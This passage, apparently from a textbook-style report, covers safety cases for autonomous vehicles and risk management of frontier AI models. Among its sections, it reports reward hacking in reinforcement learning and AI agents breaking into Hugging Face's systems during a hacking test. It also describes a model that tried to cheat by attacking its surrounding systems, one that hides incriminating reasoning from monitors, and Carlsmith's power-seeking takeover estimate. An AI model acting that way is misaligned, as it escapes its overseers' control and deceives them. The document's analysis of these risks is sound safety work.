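| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | about 437 | about 80 | 82% fewer |
| Any reported injury | about 1,024 | about 183 | 82% fewer |
| Injury crash involving a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% fewer |
| Injury crash involving a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% fewer |

These differences are far too large to be due to chance. Even the first row, with only about three Waymo crashes, is consistent with a reduction of at least 85%. The pattern by crash type is also plausible. Injury crashes between vehicles at intersections fell by 96%, but rear-end injury crashes fell by only 48%. A smaller drop makes sense there because a careful driver can do little about being hit from behind.

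The choice of comparison affects the results more than chance does. People fail to report about a third of injury crashes to the police, so Waymo raises the human injury rate to compensate. Without this adjustment, its cars would still have roughly three quarters fewer injury crashes than human drivers. Waymo does not adjust the human rates for serious injuries or airbag deployments, which probably makes its advantage on those measures look slightly too small.

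The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US insurers fund, independently compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the crash reports and judged which incidents a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Over about 50 million driverless miles up to the end of 2024, Waymo had 68% fewer of these crashes than human drivers, with an uncertainty range of 60% to 75%. In Austin its rate was 3% higher, but that figure is based on two crashes.

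Waymo estimates that human drivers in San Francisco have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while the IIHS team estimates 1.27. Most of the gap is probably because Waymo focused on the busiest districts and adjusted for unreported crashes, while the IIHS team used the whole urban area. The two teams also counted Waymo's own injuries differently. Even with such different baselines, both found that Waymo's cars had fewer injury crashes than human drivers, 90% fewer in Waymo's analysis and 76% fewer in the IIHS team's.

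Insurance claims support the same conclusion. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study of 25.3 million Waymo miles, conducted by the insurer Swiss Re with Waymo. Injury claims were 92% lower than for human drivers in general and 90% lower than for people driving the newest cars, so modern safety equipment does not explain the difference.

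Part of Waymo's advantage comes from cars with nobody inside to be hurt, as in 31 of the 64 crashes that Teoh and colleagues counted. Empty cars cannot explain the fall in pedestrian injuries or airbag deployments, which happen whether or not anyone is in the car. The human average also includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers, so a town that hires sober professional bus drivers should expect its shuttle to beat a higher standard.

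None of this can be applied to other companies. Most do not publish their mileage, so outsiders cannot calculate their crash rates. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) instead compares the mix of crash types, which doesn't require mileage, but this comparison can't show whether a company's cars crash less often than human drivers do.

Waymo does not yet publish a separate comparison for deaths because, it says, it has driven too few miles for a statistically meaningful result. According to IIHS figures, human drivers in the areas studied were involved in about one fatal crash per 45 million miles, which would mean about six over Waymo's 271 million miles. Even if Waymo cars had been involved in only two, chance alone could produce a number that low about 6% of the time. By the rule of three, a fleet with no fatal crashes would need to drive about 136 million miles to show that its fatal crash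 rate was lower than that of human drivers. One fatal crash would raise that to about 215 million, even if another driver caused it.

### What a safety case contains

Before each release, Waymo claims in a safety case that its cars are safe enough. It uses its crash statistics afterwards to check whether the process worked, not to make that claim.

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Britain made safety cases compulsory for offshore oil platforms after a fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. The nuclear and railway industries use them too, and developers of frontier models have begun to write them. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the three basic parts of a safety case. A claim is a statement that is either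 true or false. Evidence is something a reader can check, such as a test result. The argument explains why the evidence supports the claim. Many engineers also record reasons why the claim might still be false, and what they have done about each one.

Here is a small part of a case for the shuttle, which now has a camera and a radar that can each trigger the brakes:

- Claim: By day, on the route between the station and the hospital, the shuttle fails to brake for at most 1 in 15,000 people who step into its path.
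- Argument: The camera and the radar each miss fewer than 1 person in 1,000, and at most 5% of their misses have a shared cause. Together they should miss about 1 in 20,000.
- Evidence: In 10,000 daytime trials, the camera missed four people and the radar missed three. They never missed the same person.
- Doubt 1: No joint misses in 10,000 trials shows only that the joint rate is below about 1 in 3,300. The rest depends on the 5% figure, which is an assumption. Until there are 45,000 trials without a joint miss, an employee stays on board.
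- Doubt 2: Only 60 of the trials involved a wheelchair user. The team will run 3,000 more.
- Doubt 3: The results apply to software version 4.2 only.

An engineer who distrusts the 5% figure can see how much depends on it. A summary that reported "10,000 trials, no failures" would have been true but hidden the problem. To address the first doubt, ten shuttles that each run 14 hours a day and have one encounter an hour would need about 11 months to collect 45,000 encounters, and longer if only the daytime ones count.

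### AMLAS: building the argument in stages

The claim that the camera misses fewer than 1 person in 1,000 needs its own argument, because the camera relies on a learned component. In 2021 researchers at the University of York published a method for making such arguments, Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS). Each of its six stages produces part of the safety case and the evidence for that part.

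| Stage | What the team does | Example for the shuttle's camera |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Decides which of the system's safety requirements the learned component must meet | It must detect people in the shuttle's path in time to stop |
| 2. Safety requirements | Restates them in terms that machine learning engineers can test | It misses fewer than 1 in 1,000 people within 30 metres |
| 3. Data management | Sets and justifies requirements for the data | Images come from the same camera, mounted at the same height |
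| 4. Model learning | Trains candidate models, records the design choices and picks the best | The log explains why the threshold is 0.5 |
| 5. Verification | Has a separate team test the chosen model | The team uses images that the developers have never had |
| 6. Deployment | Tests the model inside the whole system and logs its errors | The shuttle brakes for dummies on a track |

In the third stage, the team checks that the data are relevant to the real setting, accurately labelled, complete enough to cover the conditions of use, and balanced across those conditions. A set of 100,000 perfectly labelled pedestrian images from sunny California could still be too incomplete for a system used in a rainy town.

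The stages form a loop. If the model fails verification because it misses people in wheelchairs, the team returns to the data stage instead of adjusting the test. But engineers using AMLAS take the safety requirements from the first stage as correct, so if the hazard analysis left out someone crawling after a dropped phone, even an otherwise flawless AMLAS argument will omit that case.

### What UL 4600 demands

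UL 4600 covers the whole vehicle. The US standards organisation UL first published it in 2020 for autonomous products, mainly vehicles that drive without human supervision. Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, led the drafting. The standard requires a company to write a safety case and to have someone independent of the development team assess it.

Much of the text is long lists of what the case must address, including hazards and mistakes that earlier projects overlooked. Some entries are mandatory, while for others the company may explain why they do not apply. Besides driving, the lists cover maintenance, damaged sensors, and passengers who behave badly. The lists help with the main weakness of AMLAS, because a team may find hazards in them that it would never have thought of, such as people lying in the road.

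The company must also choose measurements that would show that a claim in the case is wrong once the vehicle is in service. For the shuttle, one could be how often it comes within a metre of a pedestrian while moving, per 1,000 hours. If the number exceeds its limit, the company has to investigate and correct the case, even if nobody was hurt. A similar measurement for school buses would have given Waymo an early warning that didn't depend on a collision.

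UL 4600 does not specify how safe the vehicle must be or which sensors or tests to use, so it can apply to designs its drafters did not anticipate. But, like PAS 8800, it leaves each company to decide how much risk is acceptable.

### Systems that learn by trial and error

The original AMLAS assumes that a model learns from labelled examples. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by acting, usually in a simulator, and receiving a numerical reward for good results, so there is no fixed dataset to inspect. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) presents AMLAS-RL, a version of the method adapted to reinforcement learning.

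The biggest change is in the data stage. The team writes a plan for training, a plan for its own tests, and a separate verification plan that the developers are not allowed to see. The four data properties now apply mostly to the simulator, which must, for example, reproduce the real vehicle's movements accurately. The team must also watch for reward hacking, in which the program earns a high reward through behaviour nobody wanted. Imrie and colleagues give the example of a delivery vehicle that learns to drive everywhere in reverse. Such behaviour only becomes visible over a sequence of actions, so the error log must record whole sequences.

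They tried the method on a simulated delivery vehicle. It had to reach its destination on at least 60% of trips and spend no more than 20 time steps in hazardous zones, and it could hit an obstacle on at most 10% of trips. It met all three requirements in the developers' 1,000 trials, where it completed 60.2% of trips, spent an average of 15.9 steps in the zones and had collisions on 7.6% of trips. The verification team then ran 250 trials that started close to the obstacle. The success rate fell to 57.6% and the average time in the zones rose to 23.5 steps, so the project went back to the third stage, as the procedure required.

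The example shows why a separate team should look for difficult situations, but a reviewer should have stopped the model before it reached the verification team. The developers had not shown that the vehicle met the 60% requirement, because a success rate of 60.2% over 1,000 trials has a margin of error of about 3 points. The requirement for hazardous zones set a limit for each trip, but the tests reported an average, and an average of 15.9 steps could include many trips of 30.

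### Templates for AI safety cases

Writing a safety case from scratch is slow, and two companies may use the same word for different claims. Lee and colleagues, most of whom work at Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, sorted the claims, arguments and types of evidence in existing AI safety cases and turned them into reusable templates. They also added patterns for four situations that older safety cases handle badly: developers discover what a system can do only by testing it, there is no correct answer to measure it against, the system keeps changing, and someone has to set a threshold for acceptable risk.

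Their case study is an AI system that helps a government evaluate tenders. Nobody can look up the correct score for a tender, so the natural claim is that the system does no worse than the existing process. But Lee and colleagues point out that people often compare AI with a human or automated process that nobody certified. If the officials' scores were unreliable or biased, matching them would achieve little, so the safety case should also include evidence about the officials' scoring.

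A safety case can also become outdated when a system is built on another company's model, because the supplier can update the model without notice. The evidence would then describe an earlier version of the system. Lee and colleagues propose software that keeps each case linked to current test results, and a registry where regulators can compare versions. The proposal is sensible for a tender system that depends on a supplier's model, but hundreds of automatic updates could make a case harder to read and an important change easy to miss.

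### Do safety cases make anything safer?

Nancy Leveson, who helped develop STPA, argued in a 2011 paper that safety cases encourage confirmation bias. People who set out to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is and explain away the rest. She would rather engineers try to show that the system is dangerous, as they do in hazard analysis. One response is to make the search for counter-evidence part of the safety case, by recording doubts and paying an independent team to add more. This probably helps, but only if someone rewards the team for finding problems, because a person in a hurry to finish the case will record minor doubts that are easy to answer.

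The most damaging example is the Nimrod, a British military patrol aircraft. In 2006 one caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had probably reached a hot pipe, in a design that had been dangerous for decades. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had completed a safety case for the aircraft only the year before, but had left 40% of the hazards open and another 30% unclassified. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led an independent review, concluded in 2009 that the danger should have been found when the safety case was prepared. He found that those involved had treated it as paperwork because they assumed that an aircraft with 30 years of service was safe anyway.

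Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but rename them "risk cases", to remind authors that they were looking for risks. He also wanted them to be short, easy to understand and written by the people who operate the equipment. His advice is hard to reconcile with the long lists in UL 4600. A company could follow both by keeping the main argument to a few pages and putting the supporting detail in separate files, but it would have to avoid judging the case by its length.

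The third criticism is that there is little evidence that safety cases reduce accidents. Serious gas leaks on British oil platforms became less common after the rules changed in the 1990s, but the platforms also got a new regulator and better equipment, so nobody can say how much the safety cases contributed. Supporters reply that the evidence for detailed, prescriptive rules is no better, and that major accidents are too rare for a clean comparison. Both points are fair, but they do not justify the lack of smaller experiments. For example, researchers could plant ten errors in a shuttle's design, give every reviewer the same test reports but only half of them a safety case, and count how many errors each half finds.

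### How to spot a weak case

A reviewer rarely has time to check everything. A good approach is to choose one important claim and follow it all the way down to the raw data, much as auditors sample an organisation's files. Some warning signs are visible even before that:

- The main claim gives no route, speed, weather or software version. "The shuttle is safe for pedestrians" can't be wrong in any particular place, so no test can support it.
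- A result has no sample size. "No collisions in testing" could mean 30 trials or 30,000.
- The claim covers every trip, but the evidence is an average.
- The developers had access to the data used for the final test, or chose them.
- The evidence is about procedure. A certificate that the team followed a standard says little about how many pedestrians the detector misses.
- The case multiplies the miss rates of two sensors as if they were independent, without testing them on the same people.
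- Nobody has recorded a serious doubt, or the team closed every doubt in the week before launch.
- The case has changed nothing. If the team can't name one design change, speed limit or delay that resulted from writing it, they probably wrote it after making all the decisions.
- The remote operators have never read it. They are the first to know when an assumption fails, such as a video delay of three seconds instead of one, but they can report this only if they know that the case depends on it.

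## Managing the risks of general-purpose and frontier models

The shuttle's safety case covers one route, by day, with one version of the software. The developer of a general-purpose model can't set such limits, because the model has no single intended use. The developer also has to test the model after training to find out what it can do. And the harms that people fear most, such as a pandemic started with a model's help, have never happened, so there is no accident record from which to estimate their likelihood. Developers therefore base their risk management mainly on what a model can do.

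### An early chapter from IEEE

Engineers discussed this problem years before such models existed. In December 2016 IEEE released the first version of *Ethically Aligned Design*, a discussion document about autonomous systems. One of its eight main chapters covered the safety of artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most kinds of intellectual work) and superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). The committee warned that unintended behaviour would become more dangerous as systems became more capable, and that adding safety to a finished system might be difficult. It advised research teams to look for unintended behaviour in advance.

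The second version kept the chapter. According to an outline from Explore AI Ethics (2017), the chapter measured capability by how autonomously a system could perform across various domains, which is close to how people now describe frontier models. But it set no limits a reviewer could check, and IEEE left it out of the 2019 edition.

AI companies wrote the first such limits themselves. Anthropic published a framework for catastrophic risks in September 2023, and OpenAI followed in December. After a 2024 summit in Seoul, the number of companies with a framework rose to twelve.

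### From a feared harm to a release decision

The frameworks differ in detail but follow much the same procedure. The developer names a severe harm, describes the ability that would make a model dangerous, tests for that ability, and adds safeguards if the model has it. Someone then decides whether to release the model, and the developer monitors it and reports problems.

The most complete description of this procedure is the safety chapter of the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Independent experts drafted the code to help companies comply with the AI Act. The chapter applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which are the most capable ones. Companies may sign the code or show in another way that they comply. The European Commission has been able to enforce the underlying rules since August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview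 of the Code of Practice* (2025).

A company that signs must consider at least four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of human control over AI; and large-scale manipulation. For each risk, it writes scenarios and defines tiers based on what a model can do. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be above the model's present level. The company also estimates when its models will reach the next tier, so that it can prepare safeguards in time.

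The tests range from sets of questions to "uplift" studies, which compare how well people do a task with and without the model. Testers must also explore the model without a fixed script, since a list of known dangers won't reveal an ability that nobody expected. When the company judges the results, it has to leave a safety margin, because the testers may not have found the best way to prompt the model, users may give it better tools, and some safeguards may fail. For example, if the company believes that a model becomes dangerous once it can complete 50% of a set of hacking tasks, it might require safeguards at 30%.

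The company may proceed only if it finds the risks acceptable. Otherwise it must restrict or withdraw the model, add safeguards and repeat the assessment. By the time of release, it normally sends the EU's AI Office a report that justifies the decision and states what would invalidate that justification. The report includes at least five randomly chosen samples from each relevant test, which makes it harder for the company to show only favourable ones. The company updates the report on its most capable models every six months unless little has changed.

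After a model's release, the deadline for reporting a serious incident depends on the harm. The company has two days if its model contributed to a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious security breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to someone's health.

Like the draft standard on risk management, the code leaves the company to set its own tiers, margin and acceptable level of risk. The AI Office can question those choices, and following the code does not conclusively prove that a company has complied with the law.

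### Thresholds in company frameworks

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) sets thresholds in several areas. A model crosses one of them if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, make and use chemical or biological weapons that could cause a catastrophe. It crosses another, for automating AI research, if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times their cost, or if automation plausibly doubles the pace of progress.

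Doubling the pace means making two years of progress in one. In Anthropic's example, developers normally use three times as much computing power each year and make their methods three times as efficient, for a ninefold gain. At double the pace, the yearly gain would be 9 × 9, or 81-fold. It is difficult to measure the efficiency of methods and to decide how much of the gain came from automation. The evaluation organisation METR examined Anthropic's August 2026 assessment of these risks in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the catastrophic risk was low, but thought the models might already have crossed an early-warning threshold.

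In February 2026, Anthropic changed what it commits to do when a model reaches a threshold. It had previously committed to safeguards that would keep the risk from its own models acceptable, whatever its competitors did. It now publishes one list of safeguards it plans to apply itself and a more demanding list that it recommends for the whole industry but doesn't promise to follow alone. It argues that if a careful company pauses while others continue, the least careful companies will set the pace. This is a real problem, but the argument also gives every company a reason to wait for the others.

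*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI, concludes that it is better for a company to be honest about such constraints than to keep commitments it won't follow. GovAI welcomes the regular risk reports that Anthropic now publishes, though these still rely largely on the company's own account. It worries that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

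### How OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes two capability thresholds. A model with High capability could make existing routes to severe harm easier, while one with Critical capability could open new routes. The *Preparedness Framework* itself requires adequate safeguards for a High model before deployment. A Critical model also needs them during development, since it could cause harm before release.

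On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in an upcoming model called Astra. Under OpenAI's definition, repeated in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model has this ability if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems and write working attacks without human help. A model also qualifies if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI paused work on Astra that did not meet its new security requirements.

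An earlier incident gave OpenAI another reason for caution. Its AI agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while taking a hacking test. Astra was not involved. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in some training and a new monitoring system that uses about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false, they are expected to stop the activity.

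Astra then scored 100% on a public test of writing attacks for known flaws. The model might have encountered the answers in its training data, so OpenAI built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws in the software that runs code in the Chrome browser. Astra did well again and used two previously unknown flaws. In a separate expert-led assessment, it broke out of a protected browser and ran commands on the computer. On 1 September, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model met the Critical threshold but that its safeguards were sufficient for release. It released Astra two days later, 27 days after the first warning, and initially limited access for advanced security work to a small group of testers.

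The threshold clearly affected what OpenAI did, since the company delayed training and spent a lot of computing power on monitoring. But OpenAI had not specified how it would respond to Critical thresholds, as *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique from April 2025, had pointed out. Sixteen months later, with the model already in training, the company was still working out many of these responses and acknowledged that it needed an approach that went beyond the framework.

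The evidence that the safeguards are sufficient is harder to judge. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests meant to trick it into helping with hacking, compared with 59% for its predecessor. But if each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker who tried ten times would have a 59% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.915¹⁰). Real attempts are not independent, and other safeguards, such as filters and the monitoring of suspicious accounts, should stop some of the attacks that the model doesn't refuse. Judging the safeguards therefore requires knowing how often attackers get past all of them together.

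OpenAI also tested whether Astra would cheat on very hard hacking tasks by attacking the systems around it. Its predecessor tried this in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. This is a large improvement, but by the rule of three, even 100 tests without an attempt would be consistent with a rate of up to 3%. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) adds that Astra is less likely than its predecessor to reveal incriminating information in its written reasoning, which makes monitoring that reasoning less dependable.

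### Safety cases for frontier models

Some companies now use safety cases for these decisions. In Google DeepMind's framework, a "critical capability level" is a level at which a model without safeguards could create a heightened risk of severe harm. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) explains that the company reviews a safety case before launching a model that has reached a relevant level. The company also reviews one before large internal deployments of models that could greatly speed up AI research. In April 2026 it added lower "tracked" levels to identify less extreme risks sooner.

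In the simplest frontier safety case, the developer argues that a model is unable to cause the harm. For example, it might claim that the model can't help a beginner make a dangerous virus, because people who used it did no better than people who used only a search engine. The main doubt is whether the testing revealed the model's full abilities. Lee and colleagues point out that a model's behaviour can change qualitatively with a new prompt or further training, so a result from one set-up may not apply to another.

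Once a model crosses the threshold, as Astra did, developers can no longer rely on an argument from inability. They have to show that the safeguards work, which is much harder because people will try to defeat them. Attackers share any trick that works on a model, whereas pedestrians don't study a shuttle's detector to find out which coats it misses. A safeguard that passed every test in September could therefore fail in October, even if the model hasn't changed.

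### Capability thresholds and risk thresholds

A capability threshold describes what a model can do, while a risk threshold limits how likely and how severe the resulting harm may be. For example, the EU's limit for railway equipment of one failure per billion operating hours is a risk threshold.

Suppose two companies have equally capable models that could help a criminal attack a water supply. One company gives access to 200 security specialists, and the other lets 100,000 people download the model. If 1 user in 10,000 would attempt such an attack, the first company can expect 0.02 attackers and the second 10. Both models cross the same capability threshold, but the second company's release is 500 times as risky, even before accounting for the vetting of the specialists. The risk could also fall without changes to the models, for instance if water companies repaired their systems.

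Developers mostly use capability thresholds because they can test a model's abilities before release, but can only guess the number of future attackers. However, these thresholds leave the acceptable level of risk unstated. A company that sets its threshold at "significantly help" has implicitly decided that slight help is acceptable, without stating how many deaths it expects from slight help given to millions of people. In 2024 the researchers Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung proposed a sensible compromise, in which companies would first set risk thresholds, use them to work out capability thresholds, and then base decisions mainly on those. This requires a way to estimate how much risk a capability creates.

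### From a scenario to a number

A quantitative risk model splits a scenario into steps and estimates each one. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) does this for several kinds of cyberattack. It estimates how AI changes the number of attackers, how often they attack, how often they succeed and how much damage they do. Here is a calculation of the same general form for criminals who lock companies' files and demand a ransom, with invented numbers:

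| Factor | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 20 | 25 |
| Attacks per group each year | 50 | 80 |
| Chance that an attack succeeds | 2% | 4% |
| Loss per successful attack | €500,000 | €500,000 |
| Expected loss per year | €10 million | €40 million |

The chance of success is the product of the chances of completing each step. Without AI, the criminals might get into a network 40% of the time, reach the important computers in 20% of those cases, and lock the files in 25% of those, for an overall chance of 2%. If AI doubles the second figure to 40%, the overall chance rises to 4%. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) explains that developers who find such a bottleneck can tell which ability to test for and where a safeguard would help most.

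Researchers have few data for most of these steps, so they ask experts for estimates. Multiplying these estimates compounds their uncertainty. If the experts think that with AI there could be 20 to 30 groups, 50 to 130 attacks per group and a success rate of 2% to 8%, the yearly loss could be anywhere from €10 million to €156 million. The extremes are unlikely, because every value would have to be at the same end of its range. Researchers usually draw thousands of random combinations of values to find a more realistic range.

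The philosopher Joe Carlsmith published a well-known model of a much larger harm. In a report first circulated in 2021, he estimated the chance that AI systems seeking power would cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. Each of his estimates assumes that the earlier steps have happened:

| Step | Carlsmith's estimate |
|---|---|
| People can build highly capable AI systems that plan and understand their situation | 65% |
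| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| Making them safe is much harder than making them merely attractive to use | 40% |
| Some of them seek power in harmful ways and do over $1 trillion in damage | 65% |
| They permanently take power from nearly all of humanity | 40% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The product is about 5%. Carlsmith later raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. Treating the first two steps as now certain and keeping his other four estimates also gives about 10%. The reviewers invited to comment on the report gave totals ranging from 0.00002% to more than 77%.

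A spread like that is the best argument that such estimates are falsely precise. An estimate of 5% looks like a measurement, and a manager may compare it with a limit of 4% or 6% as if the difference were meaningful. People can also slightly adjust the estimates for several uncertain steps until the total falls below the limit. A long chain of steps tends to make the harm look unlikely, especially if the risk model leaves out other routes to the same harm.

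Nuclear engineers debated in the 1970s how far to trust numerical estimates of risk. A US government study in 1975 put the chance of a reactor core melting at about 1 in 20,000 per year of operation. A 1978 review found that the study had greatly understated its uncertainty, and the regulator then withdrew its support for the study's summary. The Three Mile Island accident happened two months after that withdrawal. It involved a small leak and operator errors, both of which the study had identified as important while regulators were concentrating on large pipe breaks. Regulators later returned to estimating accident probabilities, mainly because the estimates helped them decide which weaknesses to fix first.

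The cyber models are most useful in the same way. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* describes its results as initial estimates for others to criticise and improve, and suggests that defenders use them to decide where to spend limited resources. In the ransom example, the success rate contributes more to the increase than the number of groups, which is a reason to spend on better network security. That conclusion is much more robust than the €40 million figure. Using vague words instead of numbers doesn't solve the problem either, because two managers can agree that a risk is "low" while one means 1 in 100 and the other 1 in a million.

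### Four responsibilities inside the company

A company also has to decide who may stop a release. The EU code divides responsibility for systemic risk into four parts and describes an arrangement that will normally satisfy it:

| Responsibility | Who holds it | Example for a new model |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | A committee of the supervisory board, or an independent council | Asks why the company raised a threshold last month |
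| Ownership | The executives who run research or products | Have the safeguards ready before release and respond to incidents |
| Support and monitoring | An executive such as a chief risk officer, who does not run research or products | Carries out the risk assessment and challenges the owners' assumptions |
| Assurance | The head of internal audit, with outside auditors where appropriate | Checks that the tests took place as described and reports to the board |

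The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (October 2026) interprets these rules. It examines their wording, context and purpose, compares them with good practice in other safety-critical industries, and gives companies a detailed checklist. It focuses on the code's division into four because that part most needed clarification.

The most important separation is between owning a risk and monitoring it. The head of products wants to release the model on time, so someone without that deadline should assess the risk. The auditor then checks both. The arrangement can still fail if the risk officer's pay depends on the launch, or if the safety team lacks the computing power to run its own tests. The code therefore also requires companies to give each role enough staff, money, information and computing power. It lists protection from retaliation among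 the signs of a healthy risk culture.

Anthropic's policy gives the final decision on a risk assessment to its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy's implementation. The two executives then inform the board and a trust that chooses some of the directors. They need approval from both bodies only if the assessment relies heavily on the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the risk that other companies already create. Otherwise, oversight by the board and the trust depends on whether they are willing to reverse a decision the executives have already made.

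### How much of safety engineering transfers?

One view is that other industries already know how to manage severe risks and that AI developers fall short. The best evidence comes from *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), in which Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI, a non-profit organisation, scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover governance and how companies identify, analyse and deal with risks.

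Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that matched the best performer on each criterion would score 54%. This is the study's most convincing result, because it means that much of the shortfall isn't due to unsolved research problems, since others in the industry already use better practices.

The scores measure what companies have written rather than what they do. A company could ignore a detailed framework, or run excellent tests that it never describes. SaferAI also chose and weighted the criteria itself. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both revised their frameworks since the study came out, so the ranking may have changed. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act’s GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compares companies' public documents with each measure in the third draft of the code. Such a comparison helps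 a regulator find precedents for a requirement, but it can't establish that a company has met it.

The other view is that safety engineering applies only partly to frontier models. Lee and colleagues argue that traditional safety cases depend on a precise specification, components whose behaviour engineers understand, and a design that stays the same until the next certification. A frontier model has none of these. Its developers train it towards a simple objective, such as predicting the next word, and both its useful and its dangerous abilities emerge from that training.

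Each view is right about some tasks. Failure rates and analysis of individual parts transfer badly, as they did for the shuttle's detector. But a company doesn't need a specification of its model to appoint an independent risk officer, report incidents within five days, decide in advance what would stop a release, or let outsiders check its tests. Low scores on tasks like these are hard to excuse. Stelling and Murray's team accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field, but competitors' better practices show that companies can improve without waiting decades.

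### Outside assessors

Until late 2026, outside evaluators mostly worked with whatever a company chose to send them. For example, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but only suggested some minor changes.

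In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR employees access similar to that of its own staff. They have company equipment, a workspace and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help criminals or competitors, so it lets evaluators examine the material and publish their conclusions. Evaluators should not own shares in the company. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, as Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, but it can require redactions.

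METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) was the first major assessment under these terms. The evaluators were free to publish their main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, saying it could speed up other AI developers. METR had the right to disclose that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on it, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

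Readers therefore can't trace METR's argument back to the data, as a reviewer of a safety case should. They have to trust METR's judgment, though METR and Anthropic's researchers were unsure how to interpret much of the redacted evidence. This is still considerably better than a review based only on what the company wrote, because someone outside the company has examined the evidence and the public knows how much is missing.

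OpenAI announced in August that it would work with government agencies and selected AI safety organisations to test Astra's abilities. METR's position at Anthropic depends on an agreement with the company it is assessing. The US nuclear regulator also stations inspectors permanently at power plants, but their access is required by law, and a plant's owner can't decline to renew it.

### Laws and missing standards

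California's law on frontier models, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Large developers must publish and follow a safety framework. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. It sets no maximum probability for such an incident, so each developer decides how unlikely one has to be. Anthropic uses "catastrophic" in a broader, everyday sense in its policy and deals with the legal definition in a separate document. New York has adopted a similar law with a 72-hour reporting deadline.

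SB 53 also requires developers to explain how they use national and international standards, but no recognised body appears to have published a standard for managing catastrophic risks from frontier models. ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for AI management systems, applies to any organisation that develops or uses AI, and it contains no thresholds for weapons or hacking. The European standards body ETSI has published baseline security requirements for AI models and systems, which help to prevent theft and tampering but don't cover what a model may do for its users. NIST's draft guidance on the misuse of powerful general-purpose models is the closest in subject, but it is voluntary and sets no requirements.

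In Europe, the AI Act lets providers of the most capable models rely on the code of practice until a harmonised standard is available. Unlike the code, such a standard would give providers a presumption of conformity. But the first harmonised standards the Commission requested for the Act were for high-risk systems such as hiring tools, not for these models.

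## Drafting a standard, voting on it and giving it legal effect

A committee would need several years to write an international standard on catastrophic risks from frontier models. ISO normally allows 18 months to three years for a project, and countries with just over a quarter of the votes can block the result. In Europe, a finished standard can also gain legal effect, so it is important who writes it and who can read it.

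### From proposal to publication

ISO and IEC share one set of rules, under which a project has seven stages: preliminary, proposal, preparatory, committee, enquiry, approval and publication. Each country takes part through a national standards body, such as BSI in Britain. Countries that commit to working actively on a committee are its participating members, or P-members.

A proposal needs the support of two-thirds of the P-members that vote, and four or five of them must promise to send experts. These experts form a working group and write a working draft. They give their own professional opinions instead of following instructions from their countries. The text then becomes a committee draft, the national bodies comment on it, and the working group has to answer their comments.

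The committee needs consensus before the draft can move on. CEN's *Enquiry/Formal Vote* defines this as general agreement without sustained opposition on substantial issues from "any important part of the concerned interests". A single company that keeps objecting therefore can't stop a draft, but small businesses or consumer groups as a whole might. The committee's leaders have to judge whether the opposition is important enough to prevent consensus.

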